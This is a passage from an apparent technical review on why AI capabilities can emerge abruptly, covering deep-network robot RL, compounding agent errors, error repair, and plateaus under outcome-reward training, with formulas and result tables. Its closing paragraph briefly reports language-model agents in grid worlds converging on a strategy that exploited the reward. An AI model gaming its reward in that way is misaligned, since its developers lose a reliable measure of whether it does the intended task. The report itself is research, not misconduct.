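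In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) look for a compact mechanism inside the network that explains a new ability, and check whether altering it changes the behaviour. The rotation circuit for modular addition is an example of such a mechanism. They consider an abrupt curve neither necessary nor sufficient for a new ability. Researchers have not yet applied this standard to most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue.

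### Very deep networks in reinforcement learning

The clearest jumps in performance with model size in reinforcement learning come from simulated robots, not language models. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms, four-legged "ants" and humanoids to reach goals. The reward was sparse, with a robot earning 1 for each time step it spent near the goal and nothing for getting halfway. Its score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that it spent near the goal.

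A robot that never reaches its goal would learn nothing from this reward alone. Wang and colleagues instead used contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns from wherever the robot happens to go:

1. The robot moves around, and the training program stores its paths.
2. One network converts the robot's current state and action into a list of numbers. Another does the same for a possible goal. The closer the two lists are, the higher the score $f$ for that combination.
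3. For each stored state and action, the program picks a state that the robot reached later on the same path, and treats it as the correct goal. States from other paths serve as wrong goals.
4. Training raises the score of the correct goal relative to the wrong ones.
5. A third network, the actor, learns to choose actions with a high score for the goal that the robot has to reach.

The quantity that step 4 minimises is

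$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g^{+})}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}},$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $g^{+}$ the correct goal, and the $g_j$ are all the goals under comparison. If a robot sets out for one corner of a maze and ends up in another, it still learns something about reaching the second corner. Under GRPO, a group of failed rollouts teaches the model nothing.

Earlier work on these tasks typically used networks with four layers. Wang and colleagues trained separate networks with 8, 16, 32 and 64 layers, and continued up to 1,024 on the humanoid mazes. (At 1,024 layers they had to limit the actor to 512, because its training became unstable.) The average scores rose greatly:

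| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid without a maze | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 |

Scores often jumped at a critical network depth instead of rising evenly. The jump came at 8 layers in Ant Big Maze and at 64 in Humanoid U-Maze, where still deeper networks produced further jumps.

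The humanoid's behaviour also changed with network depth. Without a maze, it fell over or threw itself towards the goal with four layers, but walked upright with 16. In the U-Maze, where a wall blocks the direct route, it still struggled to get around the wall and collapsed with 64 layers, even though its score had already jumped. With 256 layers, it could propel itself over the wall, or sit on top and wriggle across. The largest jump in score and the most striking change in behaviour can therefore come at different depths.

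For the ants, the researchers examined a related maze in which the robot must first move away from its goal. The four-layer network rated positions roughly by their straight-line distance from the goal, ignoring the wall, while the 64-layer network's ratings followed the route around it. Ratings that follow the route are closer to what planning requires, although a network can rate positions well without planning.

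On another test, the effect of depth looked more gradual. Wang and colleagues trained ants only on goals at most 3 units from the start, then tested them on goals 4 to 6 units away. Networks with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goals. Those with 16 layers had moderate success, and those with 64 sometimes reached the farthest goals.

To find out why depth helped, the researchers let one network control the robot and trained two others, one deep and one shallow, only on the resulting paths. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when a deep network had gathered the paths, but both did badly when a shallow network had gathered them. A deep network therefore needs varied experience to benefit from its depth, and its depth helps it gather that experience. This mutual dependence could contribute to the jumps, just as mutual dependence between the parts of a circuit may contribute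 to jumps in supervised training.

The benefit of depth depended heavily on the training method. Standard algorithms that learn value estimates from the reward did no better with more than 4 layers. Contrastive learning from a fixed set of recorded paths also gained little from depth, and its scores on two of three tasks fell drastically between 4 and 64 layers.

It is also uncertain how abrupt the jumps were, because the researchers doubled the depth each time. A jump at 64 layers means only that the score rose a lot somewhere between 32 and 64 layers. Networks with 40, 48 and 56 layers might have shown a gradual rise. The scoring method could also make a jump sharper, because a robot that learns to cover more of the maze scores nothing until it gets close to the goal.

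Above all, these jumps appear between networks of different sizes, not during one network's training. Each network was trained from scratch, and a 64-layer network may have improved gradually throughout training. Developers of language-model agents normally choose a model's size before reinforcement learning begins, so a critical depth can help explain why one model learns a task and another doesn't, but not why a single model would suddenly improve halfway through a run.

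## How errors compound over a long task

A single model can seem to improve suddenly during training simply because a long task succeeds only if many steps go right. Small, steady gains in the reliability of each step can therefore compound into a large gain on the whole task. The same arithmetic makes exact-match scores on five-token answers jump, but an agent's task may have a hundred steps.

### The simplest model

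Suppose a task has $L$ steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent gets the first two steps right with probability $p \times p$, the first three with probability $p^3$, and the whole task with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^L.$$

To find the horizon $H$ that the agent completes half the time, set $p^H = 0.5$ and take logarithms:

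$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon = 1 - p$ is the error rate per step, and the approximation holds when $\varepsilon$ is small. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon:

| Error rate per step | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 10-step task | 43% | 66% | 82% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Success on a 100-step task | 0.02% | 2% | 13% | 37% | 61% | 78% |
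| Horizon at 50% success (steps) | 8 | 17 | 34 | 69 | 138 | 277 |

The horizon doubles steadily. On the 100-step task, the same progress looks like almost no improvement followed by a steep climb. On the 10-step task, it looks like a slowdown, which is why Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) warn against judging progress by short tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

Whether the climb counts as abrupt depends on the length of the task. Suppose the agent starts with a 20% error rate per step and each halving of that rate takes the same amount of training. On a 100-step task, success stays below 10% for about three halvings and reaches 90% after another 4.4, so the rise takes longer than the plateau. On a 10,000-step task, the rise still takes about 4.4 halvings, but it looks more abrupt because the plateau before it lasts almost ten. Steady halving is also a generous assumption, because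 an agent trained on an outcome reward learns little while it almost never succeeds.

This kind of jump disappears if researchers plot per-step reliability instead. The jump still matters in practice, because a program may not build even with 95 of its 100 faults fixed.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a version of this model that measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the agent's chance of success. The model predicts that tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

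Ord changed position in February 2026. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had fitted the same kind of data with a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, $s$ sets the time scale, and $k = 1$ gives a constant failure rate. The estimates of $k$ clustered around 0.6 for AI agents. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that agents become less likely to fail per minute as a task continues.

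Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that that conclusion doesn't follow, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It completes 63% of ten-minute tasks. If all tasks shared one constant failure rate, it would complete 39% of twenty-minute tasks. It actually completes 47%, although its failure rate never changes within any task.

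Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations, since large differences in difficulty make two runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao found no evidence of a falling failure rate in any model's repeated runs, and found signs of a rising rate for the five strongest models in one data set. This reading assumes that an hour-long task resembles the first hour of a longer one, which the data can't confirm.

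The value of $k$ also determines how steeply success on a task climbs as agents improve. Ord reports that newer models have a longer time scale $s$ but about the same $k$. If so, success on a task rises from 10% to 90% over about $4.4/k$ doublings of $s$, which is 7.4 doublings for $k = 0.6$ but only 2.2 for $k = 2$. Average success over many tasks can therefore rise gently even when success on each task rises steeply.

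### One mistake makes the next more likely

Sinha and colleagues studied individual steps using a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and in every turn the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best model's chance of a run without errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

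Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did on turn 100. Larger models coped better with a long record when it was correct, but errors still lowered their accuracy.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models optimize for success instead of the most likely continuation of the text. But the models' input also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so training may not be the whole explanation.

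Errors cluster in real work too. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs, most of them with a human-checked label for every step:

| Chance that the next step is wrong | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use in a terminal | 5.3% | 58.1% |

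Some of this difference may arise because hard tasks produce errors throughout. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this objection about such observational data.

Clustering can make an error-free run more likely than $p^L$ predicts. At the software-engineering rates, the share of wrong steps would settle at about 4.8%. If these errors were independent, an agent would complete 28 steps, the average length of those runs, without a mistake 25% of the time. With clustering, it would do so 43% of the time, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs.

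Performance can also fall faster than $p^L$ predicts as tasks get longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found such a drop on repetitive tasks, typically after 10 to 300 items. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports a similarly sharp collapse as agents have more to keep track of. Both results describe how performance changes with task difficulty, not with training time.

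### Repairing errors

One mistake often doesn't ruin a task, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses a model in which the agent's work is sound, contains an error, or has failed for good. At each step, sound work acquires an error with probability $q$. If the work already contains an error, at each step the agent repairs it with probability $r$, or the error becomes fatal with probability $b$.

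An error becomes fatal before the agent repairs it with probability $b/(b+r)$. Over a long task, the agent therefore behaves roughly as if it had an error rate of

$$\varepsilon \approx q \times \frac{b}{b+r}$$

and no ability to repair anything. The paper uses $q = 3\%$ and $b = 5\%$ as an illustration. With those values, the chance that the work is sound after 100 steps depends heavily on $r$:

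| Chance of repair per step | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work is sound after 100 steps | 5% | 36% | 53% | 69% | 82% |

The agent is equally likely to spoil correct work in every column. The first ten points of repair ability help the most, so on a task of this length, success would start to rise as soon as the agent began learning to repair its errors.

Agents repair many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,403 errors in agents' work on websites and desktop applications. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. They completed 60% of the tasks on which they repaired every error, 21% of those on which they repaired none, and 18% of those on which they repaired only some. The tasks with every error repaired may have been easier, which could explain part of the gap, but the 18%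 figure suggests that one remaining error is often enough to make a task fail.

Newer models also repair more of their errors. On tasks where all the models compared made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also found that newer agents were much better than an older GPT-4 model at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

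An agent's chance of recovering from a mistake depends on its environment as well as the model. Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time after a first mistake. These agents usually didn't notice the mistake through their own reasoning, but learned of it from failing tests and error messages. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The researchers attribute this low success rate to poorer feedback.

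Developers can also add error correction outside the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system took repeated votes among model outputs at each step and completed more than a million steps without a mistake. Without correction, finishing a million steps half the time would require an error rate below 0.7 per million steps.

### What multi-turn reinforcement learning improves

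Reinforcement learning could raise success on long tasks by reducing mistakes or by improving recovery from them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tried to separate these two effects. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly using GRPO with an outcome reward, and compared the trained models with the originals.

The researchers could score individual steps reliably on two of their tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to a goal within 70 moves, and they calculated the exact value of each possible move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees the test results and revises it, over at most ten turns. Each step's score is the share of tests the submitted program passes.

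For whole tasks, they used Pass@(K,T), which Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced. It is pass@k with each of the $K$ attempts limited to $T$ turns. A larger $K$ gives the agent more fresh starts, while a larger $T$ gives it more time to put mistakes right. With eight attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model had these success rates before and after training:

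| Share of the full turn limit | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, before | 30.3% | 49.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| FrozenLake, after | 28.7% | 55.1% | 68.1% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT, before | 34.0% | 43.5% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT, after | 29.2% | 48.0% | 56.0% | 59.0% |

Training helped only when the agent had enough turns. To find out why, the researchers collected situations from the middle of runs, half from the starting model and half from the trained one. They sampled 16 next actions from each model in every situation. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake.

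The result reversed when the researchers introduced an error first. On FrozenLake they made a random move that took the agent further from the goal, and on DeepCoder-MT they had a smaller model damage the program. The trained model chose better in 67.3% of situations on DeepCoder-MT and 65.7% on FrozenLake. It also finished the task from there more often, at 38.5% against 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT and 51.3% against 38.6% on FrozenLake.

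The researchers call these artificial errors proxies, but they found a similar advantage with 191 tool-call errors that the models had made themselves. The trained model corrected 41.4% of them in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the starting model.

Step quality on DeepCoder-MT fell during training while the whole-task reward rose. The researchers measured step quality at successive checkpoints on the same 512 situations, all taken from the starting model's runs. When a model has several turns, submitting a rough draft to see which tests fail can be a sensible strategy, so the decline need not mean that the model became worse at programming.

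Results from other training methods support this interpretation. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training, step quality stayed level or rose slightly, and success at the full limit was about as high as before. On FrozenLake, a model trained with an algorithm that gives credit to individual steps also took better steps than the starting model. Reinforcement learning can therefore avoid making individual steps worse, but an outcome reward with a generous turn limit gives the agent little incentive to improve them.

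### Predicting success from single steps

An evaluator who tracked only step quality on DeepCoder-MT and applied $p^L$ would have predicted falling success while success was rising. The repair model shows how this can happen. Suppose training raises the chance of a new error from 3% to 4% per step and the chance of repair from 10% to 40%. Despite the higher error rate, the agent's chance of having sound work after 100 steps rises from 36% to 61%. Per-step scores that leave out recovery can therefore fail to show an approaching onset.

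Zhu, Jin and colleagues measured recovery from errors before and after training but not in between, so they provide no evidence that it appears suddenly. Task reward and step quality, which they did track during training, changed gradually, but these are averages and could hide sudden changes on individual tasks. A direct test would introduce the same errors at every checkpoint and record how often the agent repairs them.

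## Why training on final outcomes can stall and then jump

Compounding errors can make steady gains look sudden, but an agent trained on an outcome reward may not improve steadily. It learns very little while it almost never succeeds. As it succeeds more often, it learns faster, which further raises its success rate. This feedback can produce a long plateau followed by a fast rise, even on a task with a single step.

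### A single choice

Suppose a model chooses between two actions, one of which earns a reward of 1 and the other nothing. Language models choose with a softmax policy, which turns scores into probabilities. With two actions, only the difference $z$ between their scores matters, and the probability of the rewarded action is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The expected reward is simply $p$. Plain policy gradient therefore raises $z$ at the rate $dp/dz$, which equals $p(1-p)$. Any change in $z$ then changes $p$ by that same factor, so

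$$\frac{dp}{dt} = [p(1-p)]^2.$$

When $p$ is small, this is close to $p^2$. One factor of $p$ arises because the model has to choose the action before training can reinforce it. The other comes from the softmax, in which a small increase in an unlikely action's score barely changes its probability.

The time needed to get from one probability to another is the difference between the values of

$$F(p) = 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p}$$

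at the two points. As an illustration, here is how long each stretch takes for a model that starts at 0.01%, in arbitrary units:

| Probability of the rewarded action | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 10% | 10% to 50% | 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9,005 | 905 | 95 | 13 | 13 |

The model takes about 10,017 units of training time to reach a success probability of one half, and it spends 99% of that time below 1%. The rise from 10% to 90% takes only 27 units, so the onset is abrupt. The plateau lasts roughly $1/p_0$ units, where $p_0$ is the starting probability, so a model that starts half as likely to succeed stays on the plateau about twice as long.

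This jump appears on both linear and logarithmic vertical axes, because each tenfold gain in success takes about a tenth as long as the previous one. If success instead doubled at regular intervals, it would follow a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

The calculation also leaves out chance. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight rollouts contains a success, so in practice early progress would come in infrequent steps.

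Other update rules shorten the plateau. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising $\log p$ instead of $p$, which multiplies the gradient by $1/p$ and so gives rare successes far more weight. In the two-action example, $dp/dt$ becomes $p(1-p)^2$, and the time to reach one half falls from 10,017 units to about 10. The rise from 10% to 90% takes longer than the plateau before it, so the onset is no longer abrupt.

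That assumes an exact gradient. The formula in *RL2ML* (2026) shows that, with a limited number of rollouts, the method still learns nothing when all of them fail. The average weight on the gradient over many batches of $N$ rollouts is $[1-(1-p)^N]/p$, which is close to $N$ when the success rate $p$ is very low. Sixteen rollouts would therefore shorten the early plateau by a factor of about 16, not a thousand. GRPO has a similar but weaker effect because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With groups of eight, it learns from very rare successes about 2.6 times as fast as the plain rule.

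A single network learning several things can go through a series of plateaus. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traced such plateaus to the way an agent's behaviour determines its future training data. An agent that is already better at one skill gathers more useful experience of it, so it may learn its skills one at a time even when learning them in parallel would be faster.

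### Composing a step the model already knows

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyzed training on tasks that require many steps. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers.) In their task, a simple form of state management, the model receives a starting state and a list of $L$ moves and has to work out the final state. It writes down every intermediate state, but its reward is 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise.

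The moves and the places in the answer both have labels. A fixed rule, unknown to the model, determines which move belongs to which place. At each step, the model has to find the right move and apply it to the current state.

In a small transformer, a feed-forward layer applies a move to a state, and an attention layer has to learn which move to look up. Huang and colleagues assume that the feed-forward layer learned its task before reinforcement learning, and they keep it frozen. The attention layer starts by attending equally to all the moves. This set-up represents a language model that already has the individual skills and only needs to combine them.

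If the list has one move, the model is almost always right from the start. With $L$ moves, each gets only $1/L$ of the attention, and the feed-forward layer receives a blend of them. In this network, a state that a listed move leads to has a weight of $d^{\,Ca}$, where $d$ is the number of states, $a$ is the attention on that move, and the constant $C$ measures how strongly the frozen layer responds. All other states have a weight of 1.

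With 100 states and $C = 5$, for example, the model before training picks the right next state 17% of the time when there are 5 moves, 3% when there are 15, and 1.3% when there are 45, compared with 1% for random guessing.

The constant $C$ sets a critical horizon. Huang and colleagues prove that an outcome reward is enough for learning tasks of up to $C$ steps. On tasks with more than $2C$ steps, the untrained model does no better than guessing the final state, and the gradient shrinks exponentially as steps are added. It is at most about

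$$\frac{1}{L_{\max}} \cdot d^{-\Omega(L)},$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the greatest possible number of steps and $\Omega(L)$ stands for something that grows at least in proportion to $L$. The model still earns a reward occasionally, but nearly always by ending on the right state after taking wrong steps. Reinforcing those steps teaches it nothing useful.

Supervised training on the same task, with a correction for every intermediate state, succeeds well beyond the critical horizon. The network can therefore represent and learn the solution, but under an outcome reward it lacks information about which steps were right.

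### Why the learning signal arrives late

To follow training beyond its first moments, Huang and colleagues reduce the model's skill to one number. They define $\Delta$ as the probability of the right next state minus the probability of an unrelated one. Once attention is reasonably sharp, they show that

$$\text{reward} \approx \Delta^L, \qquad \text{gradient} \propto \Delta^L(1-\Delta).$$

The reward formula is the familiar compounding of per-step reliability, apart from a small allowance for lucky guesses. The gradient formula shows how fast that reliability can improve. Its first factor keeps the signal tiny while the model rarely completes the task. Its second makes the signal fade once little is left to learn. For tasks of 5 and 45 steps, the formulas give:

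| $\Delta$ | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, 5 steps | 3% | 33% | 59% | 77% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Signal, 5 steps | 0.016 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Reward, 45 steps | about 0 | 0.004% | 0.9% | 10% | 64% | 96% |
| Signal, 45 steps | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000009 | 0.0009 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

At $\Delta = 0.8$, the 5-step task gives nearly its strongest signal, about 7,500 times that of the 45-step task. A model trained only on the long task would barely improve from that point. But both tasks use the same attention layer, so practice on the short task can make the model reliable enough to start learning from the long task.

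The table understates the difficulty because a longer list of moves spreads attention more thinly, which gives the same network a lower $\Delta$ on the 45-step task than on the 5-step task.

### The difficulty gap

Whether training on the short task prepares the model to learn the longer one depends on the difficulty gap, which is the difference in difficulty between the tasks the model already solves and the next hardest tasks in its training set. Huang and colleagues analyse a training mixture in which the shortest tasks have $C$ steps and can be learned without help. Each task length is $R$ times the previous one, so $R$ measures the gap. They call a length visible once the model succeeds on 1% of attempts, and mastered once it succeeds on 99%.

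Their first theorem covers wide gaps, meaning that $R$ grows without limit as the number of states grows. Let $T^{\text{vis}}_k$ and $T^{\text{mas}}_k$ be the training steps at which the $k$-th length becomes visible and mastered, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

$$T^{\text{vis}}_{k+1} - T^{\text{mas}}_k \approx \frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, d^{\,C-1}, \qquad T^{\text{mas}}_{k+1} - T^{\text{vis}}_{k+1} \lesssim \frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, L_{k+1}.$$

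After mastering one length, the model plateaus for a time that is a high power of the number of states. Once success on the next length becomes visible, the model masters that length in a time that grows only in proportion to it.

The second theorem covers moderate gaps, in which $R$ is at least 2 but stays below a fixed limit. The bound on the rise is the same, but the plateau is much shorter:

$$T^{\text{vis}}_{k+1} - T^{\text{mas}}_k \lesssim \frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\, d^{\left(1-\frac{C}{C+R}\right)C-1}.$$

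With 100 states and $C = 5$, the wide-gap plateau lasts about 100 million units of $L_{\max}/\eta$. With $R = 3$, the plateau lasts at most about 56 units. The theorems describe the limit of very many states, so these numbers illustrate the contrast but don't predict the length of any real run.

The two cases differ in how much the model can still learn from the shorter task. When the gap is wide, attention has to become extremely sharp before the longer task gives a usable signal. By then the model makes almost no mistakes on the shorter task, whose signal has shrunk to around $d^{-(C-1)}$, or one part in 100 million in the example. Attention keeps sharpening, but very slowly. When the gap is moderate, the longer task starts to give a signal while the shorter one still does. Huang and colleagues call this a relay. They call the whole progression an implicit curriculum because the model moves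 from easy to hard tasks without anyone putting them in order.

In a smooth relay, moderate gaps shorten the plateau before the score on each length rises, so the average score over all lengths climbs steadily. The score on any one length may still go from 1% to 99% in a short time.

During a wide-gap plateau, the network makes hidden progress, as in supervised grokking, but here the progress comes from practice on easier tasks. The theory uses exact average gradients, so it assumes that training can use this progress however faint the signal is, but a real run samples a limited number of rollouts. If the model fails on the shorter task once in 100 million attempts, almost no GRPO group will contain both successes and failures, and the plateau may never end.

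### Tests on rotations and multiplication

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small transformer like the one they had analysed. The states were 96 positions on a circle, and each move was a rotation. They trained separate networks, each on tasks of a single length. The network trained on 5-step tasks soon reached nearly perfect reward, while reward stayed almost flat for those trained on 15-step and 45-step tasks.

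They then mixed tasks of different lengths. With tasks of 5, 15 and 45 steps, each three times as long as the last, the agent improved on each length in turn, after shorter plateaus. With tasks of 5 and 35 steps, where the longer was seven times the shorter, reward on the longer task stayed near zero throughout training. The 35-step task was shorter than the 45-step task in the first mixture, so length alone can't explain this failure.

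Rotations break one of the theory's assumptions because their order doesn't affect the final state. A model can therefore reach the right final state by applying the right moves in the wrong order. The researchers chose rotations for convenience and consider the effect mild at these lengths.

For a more realistic test, they used GRPO to train two language models to multiply two whole numbers with the same number of digits. A model received a reward of 1 only if it gave the exact product. They sampled eight rollouts per prompt and trained for 1,000 updates, testing the models every 25 updates on 200 problems of each digit length.

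When trained on numbers of a single length, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for the whole run on five-digit numbers. The larger Qwen3-4B-Base learned four-, five- and six-digit numbers in separate runs, which also improved its accuracy on other lengths, up to nine digits.

The mixtures were:

| Model | Close spacing | Wide spacing |
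|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 digits | 3, 6 and 9 digits |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6 and 10 digits | 4, 10 and 18 digits |

When the lengths were closely spaced, accuracy rose in steps. Each length began to improve rapidly soon after the next easier one had clearly improved, and even the longest reached some accuracy. When the lengths were widely spaced, accuracy on the second-easiest length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero throughout training.

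These results support the predicted plateau better than the predicted jump. Success on the hardest tasks in the wide-gap mixtures did not jump during the run. With longer training, it might have jumped or might have stayed at zero. The DELTA experiments on problems that a starting model never solves are a more direct test of the jump.

The comparison for the smaller model is more convincing because both of its mixtures end at nine digits. A third of the prompts in the widely spaced mixture had nine-digit numbers, compared with a seventh in the closely spaced one. With the wide mixture, the model therefore had more practice on the hardest length but still made no progress. For the larger model, the wide mixture also contained much harder problems, so spacing was not the only difference.

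### How far the theory reaches

In the theory, hard tasks differ from easy ones only in length, and the agent has a list of the right moves that it needs to learn to follow. Huang and colleagues point out that real hard problems may also need rarer skills or come from unfamiliar contexts. They also say their model can't cover planning and search. This is a serious restriction for agents, which may have to compare several courses of action before choosing one.

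Mistakes in this task are also unusually hard to recover from. After a wrong step, the model can reach the right final state only by luck, whereas a repair agent can often fix its mistake. This difference affects what the model learns. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) shows that training on outcomes makes a correct step more likely only if eventual success is more likely after that step than after a wrong one.

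In one of their examples, each wrong step multiplies the chance of success by a factor $\lambda$, which they interpret as the chance of recovering from it. The ratio is then $1/\lambda$ at every step, however long the task is. They prove that the number of updates needed grows roughly as the square of the task's length rather than exponentially.

Their contrasting example is a parity problem, in which the model must learn which input bits determine the answer. Any wrong selection of bits gives the right answer half the time, so choosing correctly for one bit helps only if the choices for all the others are correct too. If the model starts by choosing at random, the advantage of a correct choice halves with every additional bit, so learning time can grow exponentially with the number of bits.

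The favourable result concerns the number of updates, not attempts, because Barzilai and colleagues assume that the training program keeps sampling until it finds a success. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the starting model takes each one correctly half the time. If $\lambda = 0.8$, the model succeeds on about 0.5% of attempts, so 200 attempts are usually enough. If $\lambda = 0.2$, it succeeds less than once in 100 billion attempts, so waiting for a success is infeasible. The ability to recover from mistakes can therefore determine whether an outcome reward gives any signal.

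### Settling on a poor strategy

A plateau can occur above zero reward, and it may never end. Barzilai and colleagues prove this with a small example. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1 both times always earns the reward. Writing 2 both times earns it only if the prompt was 1, so half the time. Mixed answers earn nothing.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a 1 at each step. The model succeeds with probability $p$ if it writes a 1 first and $(1-p)/2$ if it writes a 2 first, so writing a 1 is the better choice only if $p$ is above one third. A model that starts above this threshold eventually succeeds every time, while one that starts below it settles permanently at a 50% success rate.

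An evaluator who saw only the initial success rates of these two models would have no reason to expect very different results after training. The model that starts at $p = 0.3$ improves from 33.5% of attempts to 50%, while the one that starts at $p = 0.4$ improves from 34% to 100%.

In other cases, the model can get stuck on a poor strategy but eventually leave it. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The model initially chooses them 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Each action's score grows at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The average reward is about 0.15 at the start, so the second-best action's score grows more than four times as fast as the best one's. The model therefore moves towards the second-best action, and plain policy gradient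 needs over 7,000 iterations to escape.

Mei and Osband analyse a modified rule that reduces the influence of rare actions with poor results. It escapes the stall much faster, because those poor results no longer make the second-best action look good by comparison. Their guarantee can fail when situations share weights, as they do in any language model. The modified rule still recovered faster than the plain one in an image-classification test with shared weights.

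Training can stall even when the starting model is good. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Plain policy gradient drives the probability of that answer close to zero, even as the average reward rises. Reward then plateaus for a long time until the model recovers that answer. The number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so cutting the error to a quarter roughly squares the number of steps.

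This construction is a worst case, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in real training. But it limits what pass@k can predict, since a model may sample the right answer easily before training and almost never halfway through.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to preserve its abilities. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. If it is weak enough to permit large improvements, it is also too weak to protect the best answer. A strong penalty works if developers repeatedly replace the starting model with the latest one as the point of comparison. For some simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, the number of steps then grows only as a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

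Agents on long tasks can commit to a poor strategy very early. Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, simulated a bricklayer's 49-year career. Working hard earns more immediately but wears out the body, which lowers earnings later. They fixed how the worker divided time between activities and trained an agent with PPO to choose how hard to work.

Eight of ten training runs adopted maximum effort at the start of the career within the first 1% of training, regardless of the simulated career length. These runs then converged on almost the same strategy. The worker's body ended at 0.52 on a scale where 1 means undamaged, compared with 0.79 under a strategy the researchers computed directly.

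The other two runs escaped. In one, reward collapsed midway through training, after which the agent switched to low effort and ended at 0.825. Because the switch began with a fall in reward, an evaluator who watched only for sudden gains could have mistaken it for a failure. With ten runs, the true share that gets trapped could be between 44% and 97%. A second simulation, of a basketball player's career, gave similar results but used the same simulation engine.

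Language-model agents can get stuck in similar ways. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes agents in small grid worlds that settled on a strategy that exploited the reward. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and a longer record of past attempts didn't help. The researchers also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied output. Small bonuses had no effect and larger ones destabilised training, perhaps because varying individual words is different from following another strategy to the end.

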